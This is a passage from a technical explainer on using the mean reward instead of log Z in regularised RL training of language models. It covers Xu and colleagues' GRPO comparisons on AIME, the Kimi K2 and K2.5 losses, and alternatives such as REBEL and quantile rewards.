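The second term of the mean-reward bound doesn't shrink with N. It comes from the passes, whose targets always ask for more probability than they can get. Xu and colleagues then give a refined analysis in which this term disappears. Normalization pulls the fitted policy back from the impossible targets, so with enough samples the fit still converges to the Lambert-W solution. What remains, apart from terms for the complexity of the policy class and imperfect optimization, is of order

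λ²(pε + ε²)

The comparison reverses for easy problems. With p = 0.5, λ = 20 and the same 16 responses, sampling noise moves the mean-reward baseline by about 2.6 nats and the log-mean estimate by only about 0.3. The log-mean estimate depends on relative changes in the sampled pass rate, which are small when many responses pass, while the mean-reward baseline multiplies the noise in r̄ by λ. Xu and colleagues find the same reversal once N exceeds about 1/p, and suggest using a smaller λ for problems with a higher pass rate.

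The argument for the mean reward is therefore strongest for hard problems. K2's training set had fewer very easy and very hard problems, because its developers kept only those of moderate difficulty. They judged difficulty by whether an earlier version of the model solved a problem in several attempts. The problems they kept could still have low pass rates, since a model that solves a problem in only 4% of attempts has about a 50% chance of solving it at least once in 16.

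### Experiments against GRPO

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, on about 17,000 maths problems. Each round used 512 problems with 16 responses each, split across 16 successive updates, so by the last update the responses came from a policy 15 updates old. The reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The gap between these rewards is twice the usual one, so the values of λ below are converted to match rewards of 0 and 1.

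The test problems come from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Scores are average accuracies over 32 attempts per problem.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8% | 32.2% |
| GSPO | 13.8% | 44.0% |
| Policy gradient with fresh responses | 18.5% | – |
| Mean reward, λ = 20 | – | 44.0% |
| Mean reward, λ = 100 | 19.6% | – |
| Mean reward, λ = 200 | 17.6% | 42.6% |
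| Mean reward, λ = 400 | 19.6% | – |

The mean-reward rule clearly beats GRPO with both models. The evidence that it beats stronger methods is weaker. GSPO matches it on the larger model, and the policy gradient with fresh responses scores only about a point below the rule's best result on the smaller one. The two AIME years have 60 problems in total, and the dip at λ = 200 suggests that differences of two points may be noise.

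The gain in speed is larger. The mean-reward run took 0.0126 milliseconds per token, compared with 0.0569 for the policy gradient with fresh responses. Nearly all of the speedup came from generating responses in large batches, which is possible with any method that works with old responses. GRPO used equally large batches here, but its accuracy fell.

Xu and colleagues also trained the 7B model with the log-mean estimate. These runs were highly unstable and could collapse even with a much smaller λ. Consistent with the theory, the log-ratios they recorded showed that the mean-reward rule lowered the probability of responses less than the log-mean rule did, and lowered it more as accuracy improved, as the factor exp(−pλ) predicts.

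But the collapse doesn't prove that noise in log Z caused it. At λ = 200, even with the exact log Z, fitting the targets would require lowering the log probability of failures by nearly 200 nats, which could destabilize training by itself. A run with log Z computed from several hundred responses per prompt would separate the two explanations. If that run also collapsed, the benefit of the mean reward would lie mainly in the chi-square penalty.

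The code departs from the theory by dividing each response's squared error by the response's length, so long responses count less. This wouldn't change the optimum under the exact rule, because every error can be zero at once. The errors can't all be zero under the mean-reward rule, and the best fit leaves larger errors on responses with less weight. A long correct response should therefore gain less probability than a short one with the same reward.

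### Kimi K2.5

The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) keeps the mean reward but changes the loss. For each token, the new objective multiplies r − r̄ by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the previous one, then subtracts a penalty on the square of the log of that ratio. Tokens whose log-ratio falls outside a fixed interval do not contribute to the policy gradient. The report describes this restriction as essential for stable training on long tasks that use tools.

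With this objective, the mean reward is almost purely a baseline. For any prefix of a response, the next token's probability ratio averages 1 under the previous policy, whatever the current policy is. Subtracting a constant from the reward therefore doesn't change the average gradient, apart from the effect of clipping. Putting (1/λ) log Z back in place of r̄ would change little except the noise in the gradient.

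K2.5's penalty is also much weaker for long responses. If each of 1,000 tokens has a log-ratio of 0.01, the whole response has a log-ratio of 10 nats. Squaring that total, as K1.5 and K2 do, gives 100, while summing the squares of the per-token log-ratios, as K2.5 does, gives 0.1. The Lambert-W solution therefore describes K1.5 and K2 but not K2.5.

### When the target itself matters

With a pass-or-fail reward, using the mean reward in place of the log partition function changes only the total probability of passing responses. Their probabilities relative to each other stay the same, so repeated rounds lead to the same final policy as the exact rule. With a graded reward, the substitution changes the relative probabilities of good and better responses.

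In the example from the beginning with three responses and λ = 2, the results are:

| Response | Reward | Base probability | Target probability | Mean-reward solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.90 | 0.348 | 0.608 |
| B | 1 | 0.08 | 0.229 | 0.238 |
| C | 2 | 0.02 | 0.423 | 0.153 |

The best response, C, gets about a third of the probability it should have and ends up less likely than B. A smaller reward weight wouldn't reproduce this distribution, because the ratio of B to A corresponds to λ = 1.48 and the ratio of C to B corresponds to λ = 0.95.

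The mean reward therefore can't replace log Z in a method that needs samples from the target or a policy that matches it, or in an evaluation that measures how far a policy is from its target. It fails completely for a filter that gives unacceptable responses a reward of minus infinity, because one such response makes the mean minus infinity.

### Other ways to avoid the estimate

Differences between responses to the same prompt remove log Z without changing the optimum. Let

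D(y) = λr(x, y) − log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

At the target, D equals log Z for every response, so one can train the policy to make D equal across responses without knowing log Z. REBEL does this with pairs of responses. GFlowRL subtracts the group's average D from each response's D. This is equivalent because the sum of squared deviations from a group's average is proportional to the sum of squared differences over all pairs.

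The Kimi loss is close to this, but it subtracts only the group's average of λr and leaves out the average of −log(π/π₀). With many samples from π₀, the missing average approaches KL(π₀ ‖ π), which equals log Z − λr̄ when π is the target. Including it would restore the correct optimum with almost no extra computation, but would also remove the chi-square penalty that may be keeping training stable.

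With the quantile rewards of Matrenok and colleagues, Z has a known value, but the reward has to be estimated from samples. With N base-model responses, the standard error of an estimated quantile is at most 1/(2√N), or 0.125 for 16 responses, and the regression multiplies it by λ. Unlike log Ẑ, this error can't jump when a rare high-scoring response appears. However, the value of Z is known only if rewards are continuous. With a pass-or-fail reward and p = 0.01, a failure scores at least as high as 99% of base-model responses, so its quantile is 0.99 and that of a pass is 1. The transformation then removes almost all of the difference that training is supposed to reinforce.
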